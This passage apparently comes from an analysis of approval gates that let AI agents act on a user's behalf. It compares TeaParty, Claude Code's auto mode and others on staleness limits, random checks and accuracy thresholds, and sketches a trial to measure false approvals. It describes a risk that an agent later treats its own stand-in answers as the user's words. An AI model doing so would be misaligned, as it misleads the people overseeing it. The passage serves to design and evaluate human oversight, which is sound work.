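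When the agent answers on Ruth's behalf, the gate records the agent's words in the transcript where hers would go. Unless other information identifies the author, the agent could later treat its own guess as something Ruth said. Each entry should therefore record whether the answer came from Ruth, the agent or a timeout.

TeaParty's gate also converts an approval into a correction if the user discussed the plan before approving it. This gives the working agents another chance to use the user's comments. But if Ruth asks what a step does, accepts the explanation and approves the plan, the gate treats that as a correction. Her correction rate could therefore fall just because she has stopped asking questions.

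### The missing field comparison

The table summarises what the developers describe for the systems that ran on real work or were designed for it.

| System | Learns from a person's answers | Staleness limit | Random checks | Accuracy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | Not across sessions | None described | None described | No, but repeated blocks return control to the user |
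| Wijesekera and colleagues' phone model | Yes | None | One question a day during the study | None |
| GitHub's pattern | Yes, through revised instructions | None described | None described | Evidence required before direct action |
| Bob's lesson system | No, it uses model-graded sessions | None described | Of lessons, not of human preferences | None based on human answers |
| TeaParty | Yes | 7 days | 15% of decisions | 85% after 10 interactions |

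TeaParty is the only one with all three guards, and none of these sources compares false approvals with the guards switched on and off.

Such a comparison would need someone to review the agent's unassisted approvals afterwards, in both conditions, without feeding the answers back to the agent. If the guards cut false approvals from 5% to 2.5% of those decisions, detecting the difference reliably would take about 900 reviewed approvals in each condition. Ruth's projects would produce that many in about ten weeks, but she would have to read nearly every plan, which would use up the time her assistant saves. Sixty users could instead review 30 approvals each. The trial would need a larger sample if false approvals were concentrated among a few users. It would also need planted errors to measure how many bad approvals the reviewers missed.
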